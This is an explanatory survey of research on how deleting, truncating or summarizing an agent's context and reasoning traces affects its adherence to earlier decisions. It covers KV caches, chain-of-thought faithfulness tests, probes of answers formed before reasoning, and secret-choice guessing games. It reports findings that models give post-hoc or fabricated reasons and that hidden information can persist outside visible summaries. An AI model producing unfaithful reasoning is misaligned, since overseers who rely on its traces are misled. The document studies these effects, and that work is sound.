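# How Pruning or Summarizing Reasoning Traces Changes a Language Model's Commitment to Earlier Decisions

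## How a language model carries a decision from one call to the next

A large language model takes in a text and produces a likely continuation. Chat assistants and coding tools call the model many times, sending it a text whenever the user writes something or a tool returns a result. The model keeps nothing between these calls. If it chose a course of action in the first call and still follows it in the fortieth, either the text of the fortieth call included that choice or the model made the same choice again from scratch. Developers often edit this text because long texts are slow and expensive to process and every model has a length limit. They delete old passages, replace them with summaries, or remove the model's working notes. These edits may remove a decision, or keep the decision but remove the reasons for it.

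### Tokens, context and sampling

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Its context is all the text it receives in one call: the developer's instructions, earlier messages, tool results, and whatever the developer has kept of the model's earlier reasoning. The model uses this context to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The serving software then either takes the highest-scoring token or samples one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. It adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next one.

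*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a causal chain in which the token history fixes the model's state, the state fixes the scores, and chance can enter only when the software selects a token. Two runs with the same preceding text are therefore in the same state, even if they seem to have made different decisions. Shkolnikov gives the example of a guessing game in which a user tells the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and to answer only "DONE". If the software always takes the highest-scoring token, every repetition of the game reaches the same state. If the user then asks for the number and the software turns on sampling for that answer alone, the runs can return different numbers. No run can have held a different number from the others beforehand, because the runs were identical until the software sampled the answer.

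Random token selection matters a good deal in practice. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 agent runs in which four models repeatedly received identical inputs. The average number of distinct action sequences per task ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Once the software selects a token, however, that token joins the text and affects every later score. Even a nearly random choice thus becomes a fixed part of the history, and it carries over to the next call if that call includes the history.

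The developer controls whether the model sees its earlier decision in the next call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls and the developer must send the full conversation with every request. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests in the same terms. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. This does not give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the conversation as input.

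The same holds for agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing. The harness is the program that carries out the actions and decides what goes into each context. Anthropic explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, resends the instructions, every prior message and every tool result with each request, because the model remembers nothing between requests.

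According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier "assistant" messages in a request need not come from Claude, and developers may write them instead. Experimenters can therefore give a model a decision it never made, along with reasons nobody weighed, and the model has no information about the decision beyond that text.

### Why the cache is not a second memory

Part of an earlier call does survive in one place, the key-value cache, or KV cache. As a model processes text, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. Serving software stores these numbers in the cache so that it need not process the whole text again for every new token. Providers also reuse the stored numbers across calls when a new context begins exactly as an old one did. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) calls this practice prompt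 caching and distinguishes it from the KV cache itself.

These numbers contain no decision that is missing from the tokens. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states as a lemma that, for a fixed model whose computation is deterministic, a token's keys and values are determined by that token and the ones before it. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) conclude in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that if a model "decides" on something without writing it as tokens, the decision leaves no trace in the hardware. Real hardware can round slightly differently from run to run, which may change the token selected when the options are nearly tied, but these rounding differences do not store a decision. OpenAI likewise tells developers that prompt caching saves work and does not change how the model generates its output.

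Editing the text also makes the cache unusable from the edit onward. *Memory as a cache* (2026) explains that a token's cached values depend on everything before it, so they can be reused exactly only if all the preceding text matches word for word. When a developer deletes a paragraph of reasoning from the middle of a history, the system has to reprocess everything after the gap. The deleted paragraph can then affect the model only through the words the model wrote while the paragraph was still there.

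*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can carry information forward outside the text of its summaries. The researchers trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks, write a short summary after each block and continue with the block masked, all within one uninterrupted call. The system computes the cached numbers for a summary while the model can still read the block, and it keeps those numbers afterwards. A version of the open model Qwen3-8B reached 66.1% this way on the problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. When the researchers recomputed the numbers from only the prompt and the same summaries, accuracy fell to 50.8%. They also put a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained a small network to predict it from the cached numbers of the next summary. The network got 60–70% of the digits right, against 10% by chance, although the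 summary's text had no connection with the passcode.

The lemma still holds in this case because the numbers are a function of tokens the model has processed, including some it can no longer see. Ordinary deletion between calls corresponds to the recomputed condition, where the model has only the remaining text.

### What a developer can do to the history

Suppose an agent is building a booking system for a small clinic. Early on, it compares two databases, PostgreSQL and SQLite, in a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes to work something out before it replies or acts (many papers call it a chain of thought). It chooses SQLite because only one program will ever write to the database and the clinic has nobody to look after a database server. Its reply to the user says only "I'll use SQLite." Forty calls later, the agent has to write the code that stores a booking. How much of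 the decision and its reasons is still in the model's input depends on what the harness has done with the earlier text.

| What the harness does | What the model receives of the decision |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything | The trace, the reply and all that followed |
| Strips the reasoning and keeps the reply | "I'll use SQLite", without the trace |
| Truncates: deletes the oldest part and leaves the rest word for word | Neither trace nor reply, though later messages may still mention SQLite |
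| Compacts: replaces the long history with a shorter summary | Whatever the summary contains, perhaps "database: SQLite", perhaps with a reason |
| Hides the reasoning from the user only | The trace, the reply and all that followed |

Hiding reasoning from the user changes nothing for the model, so the last row of the table repeats the first. Developers can easily miss this because they usually see only the user's side. OpenAI notes that reasoning tokens are invisible through its interface but still occupy space in the model's context. It can also give them to the developer in encrypted form to send back with the next request. Anthropic's sample response contains a "thinking" block with an empty text field, but this doesn't mean that the model has lost its reasoning. OpenAI also has a setting under which old reasoning stays in the developer's request while the service leaves it out of what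 the model reads. Whether a decision survives therefore depends only on what enters the model's context, and providers' rules on that vary.

Retained reasoning is any reasoning trace from an earlier turn that stays in the context, and current reasoning is the trace the model writes for the decision it is making now. A harness can remove retained reasoning without removing current reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) point out in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard chat templates of the Qwen3 models do this, since the model reasons at every turn and the template drops the reasoning from earlier turns. The clinic agent could therefore lose its old comparison of databases and write a new one. Removing the trace doesn't always remove the reasons, because the model may also have put some of them in its reply. In the runs from which Mouseli and Moayedi took their test cases, 72% of one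 model's replies and 83% of another's contained a short reasoning note outside the trace.

Truncation and compaction fail in different ways. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), an archived tutorial, implements both for a customer-support agent. The truncating version keeps the last few user turns verbatim, which takes little compute and is predictable. In the worked example, the customer first reports a red light blinking on a laptop, then mentions an overheating MacBook Pro. With a limit of three turns, the remaining history starts at "Firmware v1.0.3; still failing" and includes neither the light nor the make of the computer. The compacting version writes a summary of up to 200 words and inserts it as though the assistant had said it. The summary can preserve an old decision for a long time, but it can also preserve a mistake, and the tutorial warns that a bad fact in a summary can poison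 later behavior. The summary prompt has eight headings, including steps tried, current status and next step, but none for the reasons behind a choice.

### When a decision counts as a commitment

Commitment is how strongly an earlier decision affects later behavior. An experimenter can measure whether the model can restate the decision, whether its later actions follow the decision, and whether it revises the decision when the evidence changes. For the clinic agent, the experimenter would ask which database the project uses, then check whether the booking code opens an SQLite file. The last test would be to tell the agent that a second branch is about to write to the same database from its own server, which removes one of the two reasons for SQLite, and see whether it reconsiders.

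After truncation, the agent might be unable to name SQLite as its choice but still write SQLite code, because an existing file in the project uses SQLite. It might also name SQLite correctly and then write code for PostgreSQL. Mouseli and Moayedi found that a model's answers about a state and its actions on that state depended on different parts of the prompt, so a correct answer about the choice is weak evidence that the code will follow it.

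The idea that an agent's commitments should be open to revision is older than language models. *Proactive AI* (2026) traces it to Bratman and colleagues, who treated plans as partial commitments that spare an agent from deciding everything afresh, and to Cohen and Levesque, who formalized the conditions under which changed beliefs permit an agent to drop a goal. Later designs differ in when an agent drops an intention. A "blind" agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded, a "single-minded" agent also drops it when success looks impossible, and an "open-minded" agent drops it when the goal no longer matters. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) argues that a task field in a present-day agent has no such semantics unless the software records why the commitment is active and which event should end it. The field "Database: SQLite" records neither. An agent can follow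 it without knowing the reasons, but to recognize that adding a second server should reopen the decision, it would have to work out again why anyone chose SQLite.

Without a test of revision, a stubborn model can be mistaken for a consistent one. If two agents both answer "SQLite" a hundred times out of a hundred, their change-of-mind rate, the share of cases in which a model gives a different answer when asked again, is zero, even if only one of them would switch on hearing about the second server. *BeliefScope* (2026) notes that a model can appear stable when it ignores both relevant evidence and irrelevant pressure. It also reports a case in which a lower pressure score was misleading. An instruction to resist pressure lowered the score of Gemma, a Google model, but the total movement under pressure grew because part of it now ran in the opposite direction.

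Better designs make each kind of behavior produce a different answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly, then adds a user who insists on a wrong answer and a passage that supports a third answer. A model that keeps its original answer is stubborn, one that adopts the user's answer has given in to pressure, and one that adopts the passage's answer has updated. The passages are counterfactual, so "updating" here means following the supplied text, whether or not it is true. Firmness and openness to correction may also conflict. On 800 clinical questions, *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) found that models that accepted valid corrections more readily tended to be less stable under pressure, while models optimized for firmness could become harder to correct. A developer who measures only firmness could therefore record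 an improvement even though the agent has become worse overall.

Mouseli and Moayedi propose a measure for agents called update sensitivity, which is how far an action changes in the right direction when a new event makes an earlier conclusion wrong. They take a saved history and have the model act twice, once with the history as it stands and once with an added event that falsifies the agent's earlier note. A change in the right direction scores 1, a change in the wrong direction scores −1 and no change scores 0. They average these scores over many histories. An average of 0 can mean that the agent never changes its action or that its right and wrong changes cancel out, and telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual actions.

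Other papers use "commit" for the moment at which a model settles. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines this as the point within a single trace where the answer, which may be wrong, has stabilized before the model writes it. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) studies whole agent runs and calls commitment premature when settling early prevents useful revision. Such a run doesn't crash, and it can look coherent even though it builds on a mistaken initial interpretation.

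### The other self-consistency

"Self-consistency" is a natural name for a model's agreement with its own earlier decisions, but researchers also use it for a voting method in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Each answer is generated separately, so no earlier decision carries over to a later one. Using such a vote with three samples per problem, Kontonis and colleagues found that their summarizing models recovered the accuracy of the original models. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, uses "consistency" in a related way, for the stability of the output when the same task is repeated.

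Deleting a decision from an agent's context can mislead an experimenter when fresh runs would mostly make the same choice anyway. Suppose 95 of 100 fresh runs would pick SQLite for the clinic. If the experimenter deletes every mention of the choice from a running agent's context, leaves the facts about the clinic, and asks again, the agent will answer "SQLite" about 95 times in 100. It will look committed to a decision it has no record of. To find out how the deleted text affected the answer, the experimenter needs a choice on which fresh runs disagree, or a comparison group of runs that never had the decision in their context.

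## Cutting a chain of reasoning before the answer

The simplest case has one problem, one reasoning trace and one answer. An experimenter removes part of the trace just before the model answers and checks whether the answer changes. The model has no tool results or old files from which to recover its earlier decision, so it must find the answer in what remains of the trace or work it out from the question.

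### Choosing what to cut

Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, tried to shorten traces without losing the steps that led to the answer. They split each trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and had a language model arrange the pieces in a graph showing which step depended on which. The model labeled a step "progress" if it moved the solution forward and "review" if it only checked or restated earlier work. They then deleted a review step if fewer than two later steps descended from it, or if it lay in the last tenth of the graph's depth. This shortened the average trace from 6,468 tokens to 4,439.

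Yuan and colleagues drew 1,000 random examples from their training set to test whether the shortened traces still led to the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, answered each problem eight times from each of three versions of the trace.

| Version of the trace | Correct answers | Agreement among the eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.95% | 99.60% |
| Selectively pruned | 93.70% | 90.69% |
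| Truncated to the pruned length | 73.60% | 69.10% |

The agreement score is the sum of the squared shares of each distinct answer. Eight identical answers score 1, a seven-to-one split scores 0.78 and an even split between two answers scores 0.5. The score compares the eight answers only with one another, so eight identical wrong answers also score 1. Accuracy is a better guide to whether the answers still match the trace's original conclusion, because the full traces almost always led to the correct answer.

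Deleting about a third of the text lowered accuracy by 5 points when the rule chose steps by their role, and by 25 points when it cut by position. Part of that gap may arise because the truncated traces lost the sentence stating the answer. The paper describes them as "truncated from the beginning", which could mean that they lost their openings or that they kept only their openings. If they lost their endings, they usually lost the answer too, whereas the pruned traces probably kept it, since the graph has a separate node for the final answer. The experiment also didn't test the model without a trace, so some of the 73.60% may be problems that the model could solve unaided.

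### Deleting attempts while the work continues

Yuan and colleagues pruned finished traces, when it was already clear which steps had mattered. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, deleted text while the model was still solving the problem. They split a million mathematical traces at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", treated each piece as an attempt, and had a larger model briefly state its outcome. They then trained Llama-Nemotron-8B to alternate between attempts and outcomes. In a second round, they hid each attempt once its outcome was complete, so the model learned to continue from outcomes alone.

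When the trained model solves a new problem, the software deletes each attempt as soon as the model has written its outcome. Attempts in the training data averaged 688.5 tokens and outcomes 103.2, so this removes about 85% of the text. The average score across seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 73.6 to 67.2, which the paper reports as a relative loss of 8.76%. The relative loss was 2% on TheoremQA but 26% on AIME 2024, where the score fell from 63.3 to 46.7, or about five fewer of the thirty problems solved.

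Sarwar and colleagues suggest two causes, which they did not test separately. First, a word like "Wait" doesn't reliably mark the end of a step, so a cut can fall halfway through a calculation. This does no harm while the whole trace is visible, because the model can still read both halves. Once the software deletes the attempt, the model has only an outcome for half a calculation and can't properly continue. Second, the larger model sometimes missed or misread the conclusion of an attempt when it wrote the training outcomes. A conclusion missing from the outcome can't be recovered after pruning.

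Deletion between calls might cause a loss greater than 8.76%. Sarwar and colleagues point out that the cached numbers for an outcome still carry information from its hidden attempt, as they do in Kontonis and colleagues' system, and a new call would lack that information.

### Truncation tests

In both studies the cuts did damage, but other traces can lose most of their text without changing the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that most later work adapts. The researchers collected traces from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace to every length from no sentences to all of them, and asked for an answer at each cut. A forced answer is one that an experimenter demands before the model has finished reasoning. If the forced answers already match the final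 one, the rest of the reasoning may be post-hoc, meaning the model produced it after its conclusion was inevitable.

The results depended heavily on the task. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers were more sensitive to truncation than on any other task except AQuA.

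Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using only no reasoning and full reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer between the two conditions more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. A reply, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), objects that matching answers need not come from an early decision. A model that favors option A whatever the question will choose A both with and without reasoning. The reply proposes a version of the measure that corrects for such preferences.

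Newer reasoning models write much longer traces, but how early their final answers can be predicted still depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to answer at points throughout their reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mainly require recall, the forced answers predicted the final ones well from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the predictions began near chance and improved gradually. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model forced to answer without reasoning gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%.

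Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which an answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence in it. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest single rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually accounted for most of the increase. That sentence came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the task, and 13–23% of the way through those of a Gemma 4 model. The researchers excluded traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so these percentages describe problems on which reasoning helped. Even on those problems, much of the trace came after the answer had stabilized.

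### What a forced answer can show

A truncation test shows whether the text kept after the cut is enough for the model to produce the same answer at that point. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation. Lanham and colleagues likewise acknowledged that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning process. A forced answer can also be a poor guide to what the model would have concluded without the interruption.

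*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) measured how accuracy differs between stopping a trace early and letting the model finish. At a given point in a trace, let π be the probability that a forced answer is correct, and Φ the probability that the model's answer will be correct if it reasons to the end. Stopping there changes expected accuracy by π − Φ. If two traces both have Φ = 50%, but π is 75% in one and 25% in the other, stopping raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lowers it by 25 in the second. The paper calls π the "commitment", but π covers only what the model would answer if stopped.

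The researchers then ran an experiment that made the two probabilities diverge. They inserted a sentence into a small reasoning model's trace at 90 points where the model already had the right answer. The sentence claimed an earlier mistake and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time. When the researchers let the model continue instead, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. A truncation test right after the insertion would have suggested that the model had abandoned the right answer, although it usually returned to that answer when allowed to continue.

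Without such interference, the model usually kept correct early answers. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the model's forced answer was correct and ran four fresh continuations from each. In 348 cases, all four kept the answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average.

Averages over many traces can also mislead. Easy problems tend to finish early, so the traces still running at a high token count belong to harder problems. In the same small model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues split this drop into two parts. Answers in the continuing traces improved by 8.5 points, but the average lost 16.8 points because finished traces no longer counted toward it. Someone who saw only the falling average might conclude that long reasoning made the model drop good answers.

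It also matters whether the text before the cut states the answer. Lanham and colleagues noted that their model almost always stated it in the last steps of a trace. On AQuA, the forced answers seldom matched the final one until the last two steps. The model might have worked out the answer in those steps or just read it from the text.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, which lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the line that stated the answer and left all the reasoning in place, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Garcia also kept the correct reasoning but ended it with a wrong answer, and models with about 7 billion parameters got almost every problem wrong. A 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time, so this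 weakness may matter less in larger models.

Garcia's result also suggests a second interpretation of an experiment by Scalena and colleagues, who changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces before or after the sentence where the answer settled. When they altered half the numbers after that sentence, 72% of answers stayed the same. When they instead altered half the numbers before it and showed the model nothing after it, only 27% stayed the same. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence. But 28% of answers changed when only the later text was wrong, perhaps because that text often repeats the answer. Deleting reasoning can leave an answer unchanged even when replacing it with false reasoning would change it.

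The evidence is even less favorable for judging individual explanations. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that the standard measure based on removing steps correlated negatively with human labels. A developer who used it to find reasoning that had not produced the answer would tend to pick the wrong traces.

### Answers the model has before it reasons

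An experimenter can also look for the answer in the model's internal activity before the trace begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions. For each model and task, the researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity at the last token before its reasoning.

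They scored each probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Separately, they took 50 correct responses for each model and task and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or edited it to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed when reasoning was made wrong |
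|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results are the clearest. The probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning, and removing the reasoning rarely changed the answer. But misleading reasoning changed it more than half the time in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early "but held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can change it. So when developers summarize traces, misstating the reasons could do more harm than omitting them.

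The results for logical deduction are harder to interpret. The probes were weakest on this task, and reasoning made the larger models considerably more accurate, raising Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. This suggests that the model works out much of the answer in the trace. Even so, removing the trace changed at most 20% of answers. The unchanged answers are weak evidence of an early decision, because the researchers tested only responses that were originally correct, and a guess between two options would match half the time.

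Cox and colleagues tested whether the early signal affected the answer by pushing the model's internal activity toward "yes" or "no" along the direction the probe had found. These pushes flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. Some models then produced false claims that supported the new answer, while others produced correct facts and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from acting directly on the answer's tokens rather than on an earlier decision.

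The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. In gpt-oss-20b, Cox and colleagues' probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and pushing activations along the probes' directions had a negligible effect. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with a reasoning model's decision whether to call a tool. Their probe could sometimes decode the choice before the first reasoning token, and pushing activations along its direction reversed 7–79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark.

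### Agents that can act without the trace

An agent has more information than a model answering a single question, because its prompt contains the task, its past actions and its observations. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the action a model takes after a reasoning trace (the "CoT action") with the one it takes from the same prompt without reasoning first (the "prompt action"). To get a prompt action, they began the response with the tag that introduces an action, so that the model had to act at once. They trained models to reason before acting in three environments: simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and tool use (BFCL).

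During training, the actions the models chose with and without a written chain of thought (CoT) improved in parallel and increasingly agreed. CoT actions stayed better, but their advantage didn't grow. The models could therefore use much of what they gained from training on reasoning without writing any reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then put the prompt and the trace in conflict. They replaced the model's own trace with a randomly chosen one that had led to a different action, cut the new trace to various lengths and asked for an action immediately. Later checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved further into training, kept the prompt-based action more often. Short pieces of conflicting reasoning were especially unlikely to change it. The pattern held in all three environments. Mouseli and Moayedi also tested swapped reasoning, using an agent that tracks file locks.

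The length of the prompt may explain this effect. When these agents wrote an action, nearly 80% of their attention went to the prompt, which was usually much longer than the trace. Training on the correct action may therefore strengthen the direct route from prompt to action. In three sets of questions with short prompts, agreement between answers with and without reasoning did not increase much during training, which fits this explanation.

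A model may be right to keep the prompt-based action, since a random trace from another situation may describe objects that aren't in the room. The test can't distinguish this from a failure to change a plan when the reasoning is good. In a separate training run, Liu and colleagues took 30% of the examples and trained the model only on the reasoning, not on the action that followed. Resistance to conflicting traces then no longer rose during training, and scores on unfamiliar tasks improved in most combinations of model and environment. At least some of the resistance was therefore unnecessary for good performance.

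## Secret choices in guessing games

A model that loses its reasoning on a mathematics problem can often work out the same answer again, so a matching answer is weak evidence that it kept the first one. Guessing games avoid this problem because the task gives the model no reason to choose one secret over another. They let researchers test whether a model can hold a decision that is not in its context.

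*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argued early on that a chat model can't hold a secret choice. A person who hosts twenty questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a chat model in the same role never settles on one. When the player gives up and asks for the answer, the model generates an object that fits its earlier replies. A second request from the same point may produce a different object that fits them equally well.

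### What exists after "DONE"

Shkolnikov tested this argument on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The harness wrote the "DONE" itself, which lost no information because the instruction called for that reply whatever the model had chosen, if anything. For each model, the text was again identical in every run, so the model's state was too. No run had a choice of its own, though all of them might favor the same options.

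When the experimenter then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers spread across all ten. A second version of the game was the same except that the instructions stated that the secret choice was index 8. The models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on 8, and they answered correctly in all 160 cases when asked for the number listed at that index. In a third version, the software sampled a choice and added it to the history. Later answers followed that choice about 99% of the time.

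The models could thus keep a secret very well once it was in the text. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake an observer makes by treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. Despite the name, the model need not have postponed anything.

Models can make the same mistake about reasons. After random sampling had picked an option, the models readily explained why they had chosen it, and their explanations fitted whichever option had come up. In a control game, the instructions gave both the choice and a reason for it, that 8 is an even-numbered option, and the models repeated that reason. A model whose context contains a decision but no reason for it may therefore give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

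### How often fresh choices agree

Suppose a model has no stored choice and picks again each time someone asks. If it picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, two separate answers both name that option with probability *pᵢ*². Adding this up over all the options gives the chance that the two answers agree:

*p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²*

Yuan and colleagues' agreement score for pruned traces is the same sum.

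| Chances of each option | Chance that two fresh answers agree |
|---|---|
| Ten equal options | 10 × 0.1² = 10% |
| One option at 70%, the other nine sharing 30% equally | 0.7² + 9 × (0.3/9)² = 50% |
| One option at 90%, the other nine sharing 10% equally | about 81% |

A model with a strong favorite can therefore look committed even if it decides anew every time. A model can also look committed because the player's earlier questions have left few options. When two equally likely options remain, fresh choices that fit the earlier replies agree half the time, and when one remains, they always agree. In Shkolnikov's games, two of the five scripted questions left only option 8, so a model could have named it at the end by elimination.

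Models can strongly favor one number. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, with 200 separate trials for each number. One version of GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the figure to 89.5%. If we scale the "yes" rates for the ten numbers to add up to 1 and treat them as the chances of picking each number, two independent picks would match about 36% of the time at temperature 1.0 and 83% at 0.1.

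A better measure of commitment compares agreement within a run to agreement between runs. If two answers from one run match more often than answers from different runs of the same game, something specific to that run must preserve the choice. After "DONE", the two rates must be equal. If the software has instead sampled a choice and written it down, answers within a run almost always match, while answers from different runs match only as often as the formula predicts.

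Huang and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities of saying "yes" to the ten numbers added up to 1, as they must if the model holds one number and answers honestly. For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, so they claimed to have a number and then denied nearly every possibility. The GPT-4o version that favored 7 came close, at 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range had three numbers and 0.005 when it had forty. A total far from 1 rules out honest answers about a stored number, but a total of 1 doesn't establish that the model stored a number, because a model that picks a new number at each question and answers truthfully about it also gets exactly 1.

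Contradictions are also ambiguous evidence that a model made no choice. In a longer game, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o secretly choose an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and got through only 13.5% of games without a contradiction. When the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, it still got through only 27.5%. Many of the original contradictions may therefore have come from poor comparisons rather than a missing choice.

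Their third test has the opposite weakness, since a model can pass it without choosing numbers early. The user asks the model to think of four numbers and then duplicate, move and discard them in a fixed routine. At the end, the user asks for the last remaining number and for one set aside near the start. These two always match, whatever the starting numbers were. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, passed all 150 trials. It could have done so by making up four numbers when asked the final question and working through the whole routine from there.

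### Whether a hidden belief drifts

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked a model's secret choice through a guessing game. The model chose one of ten numbers or one of ten named things, and a second model asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers asked the model which option it had chosen, using a copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't influence later turns. They treated the answer as a measure of the model's internal belief and defined the drift rate as the number of times the answer changed divided by the number of turns.

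In the number game, the drift rate was 17% for Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek-v3.1, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Choosing at random among ten equally likely options would change the answer 90% of the time, so Claude's answers changed more often than chance. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals shift during a conversation unless the context states the chosen target.

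Shkolnikov disputes that the models had a goal that could shift. The question "which did you select?" adds text to the context, and the answer shows what the model picks with that text in its context. Luo and colleagues had set the temperature to 0 for the models without extended reasoning, which removes chance from token selection. But each turn lengthens the conversation, and a model can compute a different answer from the longer text without any randomness.

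Shkolnikov's own games fit this explanation. With no secret in the context, repeated questions produced changing answers much like those Luo and colleagues had seen. With a secret in the context, the drift rate fell to about zero. Luo and colleagues also report that stating the target prevents the shifts, but they and Shkolnikov disagree over whether the model already has a target when none is stated. Shkolnikov's argument rules out a choice particular to one run. It leaves open whether models have other internal representations that resemble targets, and Shkolnikov accepts that researchers can find such representations in a model's activity.

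Luo and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-14B on about a thousand games, with a penalty whenever a later reading moved away from the first one. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, although no secret appeared in the context. But a judge model still found contradictions in every game, as it had before training, so a model can learn to name its secret more consistently without answering questions more consistently. Ordinary training on the answers cut the share of games with contradictions to 14% but left the drift rate at 32%.

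### The Hangman theorem

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that no chat model can properly host a guessing game with a secret choice if it sees only the public conversation. In Hangman, the host picks a word and shows one blank per letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the correct ones.

They call a host "public-only" if its reply probabilities depend on nothing but the conversation so far, including the player's latest message. The game's rules fix the correct reply once the secret word and the conversation are known. The theorem concerns two properties:

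- **Consistency:** every reply is the correct one for a single fixed secret.
- **Secrecy:** until the rules of the game pin down the secret, at least one other word still fits the conversation.

The theorem states that no public-only host can guarantee both. The proof is short, and readers can follow it using just the board "_ a t".

1. Because of secrecy, there is a point in the game at which at least two words fit. Here they include "cat" and "hat".
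2. The player can make a guess that separates them, such as the letter C.
3. If the secret is "cat", consistency requires the host to fill in the blank. If the secret is "hat", it requires the host to announce a miss.
4. The conversation is identical in both cases, so a public-only host has the same reply probabilities in both.
5. The same probabilities can't make a hit certain and a miss certain. A host that chooses at random between the two replies will sometimes give the wrong one.

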